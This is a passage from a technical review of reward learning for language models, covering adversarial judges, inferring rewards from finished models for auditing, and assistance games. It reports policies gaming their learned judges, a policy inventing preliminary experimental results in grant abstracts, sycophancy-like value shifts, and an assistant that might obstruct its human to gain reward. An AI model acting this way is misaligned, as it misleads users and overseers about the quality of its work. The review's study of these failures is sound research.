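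Bou and colleagues saw a more striking collapse in a run with a frozen judge. They asked an eight-billion-parameter policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. All 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each output with a real abstract. Its prompt stated that the real ones were biomedical. The reward climbed steadily, but 125 of the last 128 outputs were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which they didn't classify as biomedical. When they instead trained a 14-billion-parameter judge alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed about as varied as at the start.

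This comparison changes more than whether the judge is frozen. Haiku is a different model that had never trained on the reference abstracts, and its reward was all or nothing. Ye and colleagues' experiment better isolates the effect of freezing the judge.

Co-training can fail in its own ways. GAD needs a warm-up in which the student does SFT while the judge learns to tell the student's outputs from the teacher's. Without the judge's warm-up, a seven-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below plain SFT, instead of 50.8. *SODA* (2026), a later distillation method, lists the warm-up among GAD's requirements.

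RARO depends on its replay buffer. Without one, the policy cycled through tricks that the judge no longer caught, until the judge called everything a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. On poetry, the rewards swung up and down even with all the safeguards. RARO steps took 15% to 32% longer than RLVR steps on the same hardware, and RARO also needed more steps than RLVR on Countdown.

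It is also harder to say what the reward means when the judge changes during training. Cai and colleagues note that their judge may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they can't extract a stable set of criteria from it. The final judge is still useful for choosing among answers. When it ran a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, the seven-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. R-AIRL's judges also picked better than chance in 26 of 27 settings. So these rewards can rank answers from a policy like the one they trained with, but they don't provide a general account of what makes an answer good.

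### Larger judges

Bou and colleagues kept the policy fixed on each of three tasks and changed only the size of the judge. In the third task, the policy reads a text description of a molecule and gives its chemical formula. The table shows the smallest and largest judges for which they report final scores, with each judge's size in brackets.

| Task | Policy | RAL, small judge | RAL, large judge | RLVR | SFT |
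|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6 billion | 0.861 (0.6 billion) | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7 billion | 0.718 (1.7 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Chemical formulae | 8 billion | 0.773 (8 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) | 0.679 | 0.945 |

The figures are shares of correct answers, except on Countdown-Code, where a readable but wrong program scores 0.2. If every program was readable, the best score there means that about 85% of the problems were solved.

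Larger judges helped on all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, smaller judges stalled or got worse during training, while the 14-billion-parameter judge came close to RLVR and the 32-billion-parameter judge matched it. RAL's leads over RLVR on the first two tasks are within the margin of error, and RAL also trained for longer. The results therefore show at most that RAL matches RLVR, which is still notable because RAL uses no verifier.

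RAL clearly beat RLVR on chemical formulae. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge's graded scores help when every attempt at a problem fails and a verifier would give them all zero. But SFT beat both by a wide margin and used a fraction of the compute. Working out a formula mostly involves counting atoms, which the model could apparently learn to do without writing out any reasoning. A developer would be wise to try SFT first, even on a task that looks like it needs reasoning.

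The size trend didn't appear in GAD. A three-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with a judge of its own size and 47.8 with a seven-billion-parameter judge. A seven-billion-parameter student did no better with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two models should be evenly matched. GAD has no gate to hold back a judge that becomes stronger than the student, which may partly explain the different results. The tasks also differ. A product or a formula leaves almost no room for style, so a larger judge can improve mainly by getting better at spotting wrong answers. Chat replies contain many stylistic clues, and a larger judge may just find more of them. Nobody has tested either explanation.

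Whether this method can scale to frontier models depends largely on why the larger judges helped. The Countdown-Code judge that matched RLVR had about 19 times as many parameters as the policy. If the judge always has to be that much larger, the method can't work for the largest models, because nobody has a judge 19 times their size. If the judge only has to be good enough for the task, a developer could use a copy of the policy as the judge. Bou and colleagues used one policy size per task, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

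RARO offers some evidence, because its judge and policy are the same model and so grow together. It trailed RLVR on DeepMath by 9.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 8.7 at 7 billion. The gap does not clearly shrink as the model grows, though the range of sizes is narrow. On chemical formulae, however, RARO beat RLVR with a judge no larger than the policy.

Letting a judge reason before its verdict might also make up for the lack of a larger model. When Cai and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning first, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%. RAL's judges never reason, so a frontier developer with no larger model to use as a judge could still try adding reasoning. Each verdict would then take much more compute, because the judge would have to write out its reasoning for every answer it scores.

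The trend is therefore encouraging for short, exact answers and judges of up to 32 billion parameters, but three tasks are too few to extrapolate it with any confidence to a policy with hundreds of billions of parameters. These tasks also have a verifier that a laboratory could use instead, and the method would be most useful for tasks without one.

### Grant abstracts that pass as real

Bou and colleagues' final experiment is of that kind. The policy, now with 32 billion parameters, was given the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and wrote the abstract. The judge had 235 billion parameters and was trained on about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 fiscal year, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them. Evaluators read a title with a real abstract and a generated one, and had to say which was generated. The table gives the share of comparisons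 they got wrong, which would be 50% if they guessed.

| Source of the generated abstract | Human experts fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| SFT on the real abstracts | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| The policy after RAL | 55% | 35% |

The human experts all had or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field, and after RAL they couldn't tell the difference. It is less certain how much of that is due to training. The 55% has a margin of error of nine points, and if the 44% has a similar one, the two ranges overlap. The results from the five language models are clearer evidence of a change, although the models still identified the generated abstract about two times in three.

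This is encouraging evidence that the method can run at all, since training did not break down with a judge as large as some leading models, although the policy was smaller. The share of language models fooled fell and recovered several times, and the judge's accuracy went up and down with it. The reward is little help in deciding when to stop training, because it depends on how well the judge is doing at that moment. Bou and colleagues could follow progress with outside evaluators, but a developer training a model for expert work would lack an independent measure of quality.

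Passing as real is also a strange measure of quality. By this measure, the 32-billion-parameter model was better before any training than three much newer commercial models, probably because the experts recognised the commercial models' style rather than because it writes better grant proposals. RAL's success could likewise consist largely of sounding like a grant applicant. Bou and colleagues did find more substance in the later abstracts they read, such as aims designed to test a stated hypothesis and experiments that address other explanations. However, they looked at only some of the outputs, and nobody rated the proposals' scientific merit.

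One of the abstracts that fooled all five language models and most of the human experts proposes a new treatment for acute kidney injury. It reports that in preliminary studies the treatment worked in mice, and did so better than the most advanced drug in clinical development. The policy had seen only the title, so it made these results up. Real applicants describe preliminary findings they have obtained, so a judge that learns from their abstracts rewards such descriptions. But it can't tell from the text whether the experiment took place, and neither could a larger judge. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge, so that the judge can compare the abstract with the data.

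## Experiments that infer the reward behind a finished model

Researchers also use IRL to infer what a finished model's training rewarded, treating the model as the expert and its replies as the demonstrations. This would interest an auditor who has access to a commercial model but not to the developer's reward function. It also lets researchers test an IRL method in a way that human demonstrations don't allow. They can train a model on a known reward, withhold that reward from the method, and compare it with the reward the method infers.

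If RLHF optimises perfectly, anyone with both the finished model (π) and the reference model (π_ref) can recover the reward, up to one constant per prompt, by computing β log(π/π_ref). For example, if training at β = 0.1 raised one reply's probability from 1% to 4% and left another's at 1%, the first reply's reward must be higher by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. In practice, training doesn't optimise perfectly and outsiders seldom have the reference model, so an auditor may have to learn a separate reward function from the model's replies.

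### Recovering a known toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a known reward from two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The reward came from a toxicity classifier and was higher for less toxic text. They compared non-toxic texts, representing the model after RLHF, with toxic texts, representing the model before it. Their recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the base model's hidden representation, its internal summary of a text, and only the weights in that sum are trained. If x is the non-toxic text's reward minus the toxic text's, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a pair in the wrong order counts double. This is a max-margin method, which aims to make the difference in reward between the two kinds of text as large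 as possible.

The recovered reward classified 84% of texts correctly with the smaller model and 89% with the larger one. In a separate error analysis on 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99% of the harmless sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, or about 75% overall.

Both recovered rewards also agreed with the human labels slightly more often than the true reward, a toxicity classifier, did. This is unexpected, even though it would help a toxicity filter, because an exact copy of the classifier would have repeated its mistakes. The likely reason is that the training texts came from a public collection of labelled comments, which stood in for the output of a perfectly trained model. The method could then learn toxicity from the labels without learning much about the classifier.

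Joselowitz and colleagues also used demonstrations from an RLHF run that had barely changed the model. The reward recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance, and the one recovered from the larger model identified at most 20% of toxic texts. No IRL method could have done much better, because behaviour that training has barely changed contains almost no evidence about the reward.

A more revealing test changed the wording of individual comments. The three rewards have different scales, so the numbers below can be compared only within a column.

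| Text | True reward | Recovered, 70 million | Recovered, 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to stop editing a page, ending in an insult | 1.28 | 1.37 | −8.74 |
| The same request without the insult | 4.13 | 1.39 | −2.27 |
| A polite notice about deleting an article | 5.21 | 14.29 | 18.28 |
| The same notice in other words | 5.28 | 6.62 | 7.75 |

Removing the insult raised the true reward but hardly changed the smaller model's recovered reward. Rewording the polite notice cut both recovered rewards by more than half, although the true reward stayed almost the same. All three rewards still classify the notice as harmless, so a test of classification accuracy would not detect the difference.

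The recovered rewards also disagreed with each other. Joselowitz and colleagues trained the smaller model's reward for 60 epochs and treated each epoch's result as a separate reward function. Eight of these classified about equally well, but some penalised toxic text heavily while others mainly gave high scores to harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in training. But the relative sizes of the rewards matter, because a policy trained on a heavier penalty may give up more helpfulness to avoid it. All 60 versions came from a single run, so independent runs might disagree more.

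The recovered reward was still good enough to train on. Training with the true reward lowered the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training with the recovered reward lowered it to 6.2%. The larger model's results also matched closely, falling from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and 22.3% with the recovered one, but this is weak evidence because even the true reward had little effect.

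### A distribution over rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), by part of the same team, estimates the size of this ambiguity. The method starts with a broad probability distribution over the reward's weights and narrows it with data. Each data point is a pair of continuations of the same prompt, each about 20 tokens long, one from the model before RLHF and one from the model after. For each possible set of weights, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the trained model's text is the better one. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the weights that fit the data. The exact result is too hard to compute, so the method approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

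They do this in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced. They measure the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of all the weights' variances. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after fitting in a single round and −897 after five. Because the sum covers 2,048 weights, one for each of the model's hidden dimensions, this difference means the typical variance was only about 29% lower after five rounds than after one.

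The same arithmetic affects the comparison between model sizes. Bou, Patel and colleagues tested models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and they take a log-determinant of −1,285 on Llama-3.1-8B as a sign that rewards become easier to identify with scale. But that model has 4,096 hidden dimensions, so its log-determinant is −0.31 per weight, compared with −0.44 for the smaller Llama, which means the larger model's reward was more uncertain per weight.

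Other measures did improve with model size, at least for toxicity. From the smaller Llama to the larger, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 75.2% to 77.3%, and F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.75 to 0.85 on single texts. When the known reward measured helpfulness instead, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose only from 72.5% to 72.9%, and F1 from 0.63 to 0.65. The helpfulness result is probably the better guide to auditing a frontier assistant, because helpfulness depends on what the user asked, while toxicity often shows in a few words.

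The most telling result was that a recovered reward could rank pairs well and still fail when used for training. A reward fitted in one round ranked pairs as well as one fitted in five, at 76.0% against 75.2%. But when the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by breaking off or writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from the second round on, its continuations were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Accuracy on existing pairs did not reveal the first reward's failure, because neither of the models that produced those pairs wrote such fragments.

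A distribution over possible rewards also gives an auditor a warning signal, since those rewards may score a text very differently. The researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. The variance of the reward separated these from clean outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average reward reached only 0.63 to 0.71, and an ordinary toxicity classifier did little better than chance.

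They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, and they conclude that the method can detect when its own estimates are unreliable. Much of that correlation follows from the formula, though. The reward's variance is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ², where φᵢ is a feature's distance from its training average and σᵢ² is the variance of its weight, so unusual texts automatically get a high variance. The variance is useful for catching unusual inputs, but it would not reveal errors in the reward for ordinary ones. The distribution also covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. If the true objective isn't among them, more data will narrow the distribution around a wrong reward.

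### Reading the reward from the model's probabilities

An auditor who has both models could use β log(π/π_ref) directly instead. This quantity, called the implicit reward, describes exactly how training changed the model's choices. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an explicit reward, which comes from a small linear layer on top of the hidden representation. It trained both kinds on the same pairs of better and worse replies with the same loss, starting from the same six models of one to eight billion parameters. The table gives the share of new pairs that each ranked correctly.

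| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same replies paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

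The implicit reward mostly did worse when the wording changed. In a smaller experiment, the models learned to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the replies, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would get about 50% right, so training had reversed the implicit reward's ranking of nearly all the paraphrased pairs.

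The cause is that probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a model starts a reply with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 10%. Training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" might raise the raw score of "Yes" by 1 and lower that of "No" by 1. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" then shrink by the same factor, to 19% and 6%. At β = 1, each loses 0.45 in implicit reward, so training has taught the model nothing about which of them is better. Razin and colleagues prove that unseen tokens always lose or gain equally in one-token replies if the hidden representations stay fixed, which leaves the implicit reward at 50% accuracy on those tokens. In longer replies, these shifts in probability can make the implicit reward rank the worse reply higher. An explicit reward avoids the problem because "Yes" and "Sure" have similar hidden representations and so get similar scores.

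The earlier argument that rewards help because checking an answer is easier than producing one does not explain why implicit rewards generalise worse. On that argument, an implicit reward might do badly because the model has to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward, although the model never generated a correct one. Checking may still be easier than producing, and that may still explain why some policies turn out better than others.

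The exception is the move from chat to mathematics and code, where the implicit reward was ten points better. Razin and colleagues don't establish why. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explicit reward is always safer.

### Rewards inside pretrained models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, are much more optimistic about getting a reward from a model's own probabilities. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which can be extracted without further training. Their proof again treats the model's raw next-token scores as Q, so the reward of a whole reply is its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. They report that this reward beats asking a model to act as a judge and can beat reward models trained on human preferences.

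Because the true reward isn't identifiable, they instead bound the error in the predicted probability that one reply is better than another. This error is at most αHε/2, where α plays the role of β, H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. For replies of 1,000 tokens at α = 1, guaranteeing an error under ten percentage points requires ε below 0.0002. Language models are far less accurate than that on rare tokens, so the guarantee is of little use for long replies.

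The larger problem is that the "expert" whose reward is inferred is whoever wrote the training text, so a reply scores well if such writers would often produce it. If 80% of writers answer a question with a popular misconception and 20% with the truth, the misconception gets the higher reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof and concludes that the reward captures the data's logical consistency, but the proof would apply equally well to a model trained on bad arguments.

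In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues also found that raw log-probabilities make a poor training reward.

Developers can avoid the misconception problem by showing the model an answer, asking whether it is correct, and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that their formula also covers this method. A model can give a popular misconception high probability as a reply and still give "Yes" low probability when asked whether it is correct. Razin and colleagues also trained a reward of this kind, and it behaved like their explicit rewards. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the hidden representations of Llama, Mistral and other general models are good at recognising correct reasoning. Pretrained models thus seem to contain a lot of information about quality, but the probability of a reply is a poor way to extract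 it. Someone also has to supply the question or the labels, which set the standard of quality.

### Politeness in frontier models

None of these reward-recovery experiments used a model with more than eight billion parameters. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) were able to study commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* by asking a much narrower question. Their method needs only the models' answers, so model size does not affect the fitting.

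They used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and has to choose among eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The probability of remark u given the true rating s is proportional to

exp(α[ω_inf U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u, φ)]).

U_inf measures how well the listener can work out the true rating, U_soc measures how good a rating the remark suggests, and U_pre measures how clearly the remark presents the speaker as having a particular balance φ between honesty and kindness, where φ = 1 is pure honesty. This is the maximum-entropy formula with a hand-built reward, and the researchers had to infer only α, φ and the three weights ω.

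On held-out answers, the fitted values had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random values, a clear improvement over an easy baseline. In a better check, the researchers instructed the models to be informative, kind or both, so they knew part of the objective. The inferred weights shifted in similar ways across all three companies' models, and more sharply than they do in people given the same goals. Letting a model reason briefly before answering also raised φ by about 0.23.

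One of these shifts is harder to interpret. When the models were told to make the listener feel good, the main changes were a fall in φ and a rise in the weight on self-presentation, rather than a rise in the weight on kindness. That would fit a speaker who wants to appear kind, and Murthy and colleagues read it as a sign of sycophancy. But a kind remark often also makes the speaker look kind, so the fit may have trouble separating the two motives. They also warn that the parameters of a fitted model this complex can be hard to infer reliably, and that the goals it assumes may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

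They also followed two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, through eight preference-training runs. The weights inferred for the models' values changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback data that emphasised truthfulness raised the weight on information, but the choice of starting model mattered more than the feedback data or the training method. So the values inferred from a finished model may reflect its pretraining more than the reward its developer used. An auditor can separate these two influences only by comparing the model with an earlier version.

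### Predicting choices without knowing the objective

*IR³* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom used IRL to audit finished models. Its method learns a separate reward network, then uses interpretability tools to look for features linked to reward hacking. Such tools could help with the fragments that Llama-3.2-1B produced, where the reward predicted choices well but left out the need to write sensible sentences.

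Larger models would probably improve the predictions, but they would also make the objective harder to define. In the toxicity experiments, one classifier supplied the whole reward, and the auditors knew they were looking for toxicity when they chose prompts and features. A frontier model goes through several stages of training with demonstrations, learned rewards and automatic checkers, so there may be no single function to recover. An auditor would also have to guess which behaviours to examine. For example, a model rewarded for user approval and one rewarded for accuracy give the same answer whenever users recognise the truth, so to tell them apart the auditor would have to think to test cases where users are wrong.

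## Experiments with assistants that infer what the user wants

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which of a few recipes a person wanted to cook. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about 10^400 possible goals in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. It is still the largest test of a full assistance game, and they also proposed a way to do the same with language models.

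### Helping to build an unseen house

A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. At each step, each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. With ten block types, counting air, there are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. The two share a reward for progress towards the blueprint. A correct action earns a point and an incorrect one generally loses a point. All tests use houses that the assistant did not see in training.

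Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives in its rollouts. PPO easily learned to build a house from a visible blueprint, but without the blueprint, its assistant built 0% of the house. The reward was too noisy to learn from, because it also depended on the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the next block often lost a point. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

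Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type, raised the share of the house it built to 7%. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by preventing the human from building.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching a tree of possible future moves with guidance from a neural network. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move from the rules. An assistant can't, because it doesn't know the blueprint or what the human will do next, so AssistanceZero's network predicts both. It has four outputs:

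- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a probability for each block type at each location of the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human could take next.

The search tries an action, samples a human response from the network's predictions, and averages the reward over the houses that the network predicts are likely. If the network gives a 70% chance that a location should hold stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chances are 40% and 60%, placing stone loses 0.2 points on average, and the assistant does better to wait until the human's actions reveal more. The training program has the blueprint, so it can correct the network's predictions after each batch of rollouts. It also trains the network to choose the actions that the search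 selected.

Working alone, the simulated human completed 71% of the house with 200 place and break actions. With an assistant trained using AssistanceZero, the two completed 80%. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the human needed only 158 actions. The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training. This is encouraging for language models, because a tree search before every message would be slow. But the search seems to matter during training, because adding a goal predictor to PPO without a search didn't help.

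### Which simulated human to train with

To choose the simulated human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models of human behavior. The table shows four of them. The third column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the next action of a person building alone, calculated from the model's prediction error.

| Human model | How it chooses actions | Probability of the person's real action | House completed after 10 minutes |
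|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises reward, with an entropy bonus | 0.0005% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | Maximises reward by search | 0.1% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | Copies the recorded players | 15% | 41% |
| piKL | Searches for reward, starting from the copied habits | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | | | 80% |

The PPO model approximates the noisy rationality that most IRL methods assume, and predicted people worst. Laidlaw and colleagues report only one noise level for it, so a better-tuned version might do better. Behaviour cloning predicted single actions well but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. piKL avoided both problems. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best with the other simulated humans, and those trained with the two reward maximisers worked worst.

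Sixteen people then each built one house alone, one with AssistanceZero trained on piKL, one with an SFT assistant, and one with an expert human who, like the assistants, couldn't see the blueprint. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one session that Laidlaw and colleagues show, the assistant built the walls one block too high. After the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the rest.

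The ratings make the comparison with SFT look more impressive than it is. The SFT assistant learned from simulated building and only nine sessions with an expert helper, while AssistanceZero trained for about eight million steps with the true blueprint as its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out RLHF, the method they hope to replace, because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. So their results can't show that assistance games do better than RLHF.

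The network was also small. By its published dimensions, it has roughly six million weights, about 500 times fewer than a three-billion-parameter language model. The grid also makes the 10^400 possible goals much more manageable, because the network predicts each location separately and needs only 11,000 probabilities to cover the whole house, ten for each of 1,100 locations. Nobody has a similar way to divide what a user wants from an essay into parts that can be predicted separately.

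### The recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to turn a conversation into an assistance game:

1. Treat the messages of the user and the assistant as their actions.
2. Collect many written descriptions of tasks that people might want done, and use them as the hidden goals.
3. Prompt a language model to act as a person with one of these tasks, and perhaps fine-tune it on real chats.
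4. Let another language model read the task description and judge whether the conversation completed the task.

For a coding assistant, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the user can't see. In either version, the score depends on the hidden goal, not on whether the simulated user is satisfied.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did nearly all of this with assistants of up to three billion parameters. They had a language model summarise what users wanted in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A simulated user sees the summary and talks to the assistant for up to five exchanges. Two judge models, which also see the summary, then score the conversation, and the assistant is trained on their scores with reinforcement learning. The method doesn't use tree search or an explicit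 belief about the user's goal.

The researchers varied only the simulated user that the assistant trained with. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, which is the usual method. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the messages of real WildChat users. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, so the training produced no measurable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time. Role-playing models tend to write clear, cooperative messages, and an assistant that practises only with them isn't prepared for people who phrase things confusingly or get frustrated.

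A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Suh and colleagues compared each trained assistant with the untrained one on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators of 14 and 32 billion parameters won 60% to 63% of the time, with no clear trend. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose from 68% at 7 billion parameters to 75% at 32 billion. Fine-tuning the simulator made the biggest difference in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on working out what the user wants.

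*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) drops the separate judge. Its simulated users have four billion parameters and produce a score along with each reply. Assistants with 1.5 billion parameters did better when trained on these scores than on those from a 14-billion-parameter judge, and training took much less compute. But removing the judge also removes a safeguard, because the assistant can now raise its score by fooling the simulated user, as in RLHF.

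### Asking only when the answer is worth it

A developer can also skip the training and have an existing model do the assistance-game reasoning while it talks to the user. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, call their version REVOIR. At each turn it works like this:

1. A language model lists guesses about what the user wants and rates how well each one fits the conversation. The ratings, scaled to add up to 1, are the weights.
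2. The model drafts an answer or plan and scores it against each guess. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes several possible questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, and drafts and scores a new answer. The average score, minus the cost of the user's time, is the value of asking.
4. If the best question is worth more than acting now, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it acts.

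One of the tests uses five guesses and five questions, so a single decision takes 25 simulated replies, each with its own revised weights and draft. Each turn therefore takes much more computation than an ordinary reply. The method doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues could run it on commercial models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as on open ones.

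One test used ADAPT, a simulated household in which the assistant prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR needed no training, but its prompt included example user profiles. Running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose profiles were among the examples. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about as many as an assistant that always asks, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

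On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR's main benefit was that the model asked fewer clarifying questions. An eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.49 out of 1 for correctness when it answered directly. With REVOIR and a tight limit on message length, it scored 0.54 after asking 1.9 questions on average. Without REVOIR, it reached the same score when it decided for itself what to ask, but it asked 3.8 questions. More reasoning did not improve decisions about when to ask. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved little.

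REVOIR can also account for the fact that a user may correct a wrong answer. Giving an answer can then reveal what the user wants, so REVOIR often doesn't need to ask a question first. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in the test with the eight-billion-parameter model, the total number of questions and corrections fell for REVOIR but rose for every other method.

REVOIR keeps more of the assistance game than the trained assistants do, since it has an explicit belief, a human model and a penalty for taking up the user's time. But the weights in its belief are a language model's ratings, not exact Bayesian updates. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided using the model's own probabilities because typos and text length affect them too much. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it would undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one. In the household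 test, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. All the users were simulated, though those who judged the factual answers were fairly realistic, agreeing with human annotators in 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer.

### Training a model to ask

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter assistant model to ask better questions. They began with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes the final prompt for an image generator. Its reward is the share of the removed details that appear in that prompt.

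When allowed one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, respectively. Training on only 290 descriptions had therefore improved the model's questions, not its guesses.

The improvement carried over to human users. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to reproduce a photograph by writing a request and answering as many of the assistant's questions as they liked. The generated images' measured similarity to the photograph increased about twice as much with the trained assistant as with the untrained one. Participants answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although they read and wrote more words in total.

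The simulated users did not reliably predict when real people would stop answering. Pranav M R and colleagues had also trained a version of the assistant on simulated users who run out of patience at random, but it had no advantage with impatient users. Real participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough, and the random model of patience can't produce that behaviour. Participants could also look at a photograph throughout the task, whereas someone who wants a birthday card may not know what it should look like until they see a draft.

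The reward in that experiment doesn't charge for questions. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the cost into the reward:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer).

The assistant's prompt includes the values of α and β. If a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, the assistant can assume the question is about the men's team, answer for both the men's and women's teams, or ask which team the user means. During training, Berant and colleagues compare these strategies by their average reward over all the meanings the question could have, because scoring them on only one meaning would reward lucky guesses and teach the model to guess.

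In one experiment, Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, was trained to help users and could ask at most one question per conversation. As the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20 points, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 100, the share of ambiguous queries on which it asked a question fell from 55% to 18%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the same penalties in its prompt but was not trained on the task, asked more often as the penalty rose, going from 24% to 50%. The trained model keeps the trade-off between asking and acting that assistance games predict, but someone still has to tell it how much the user minds a question.

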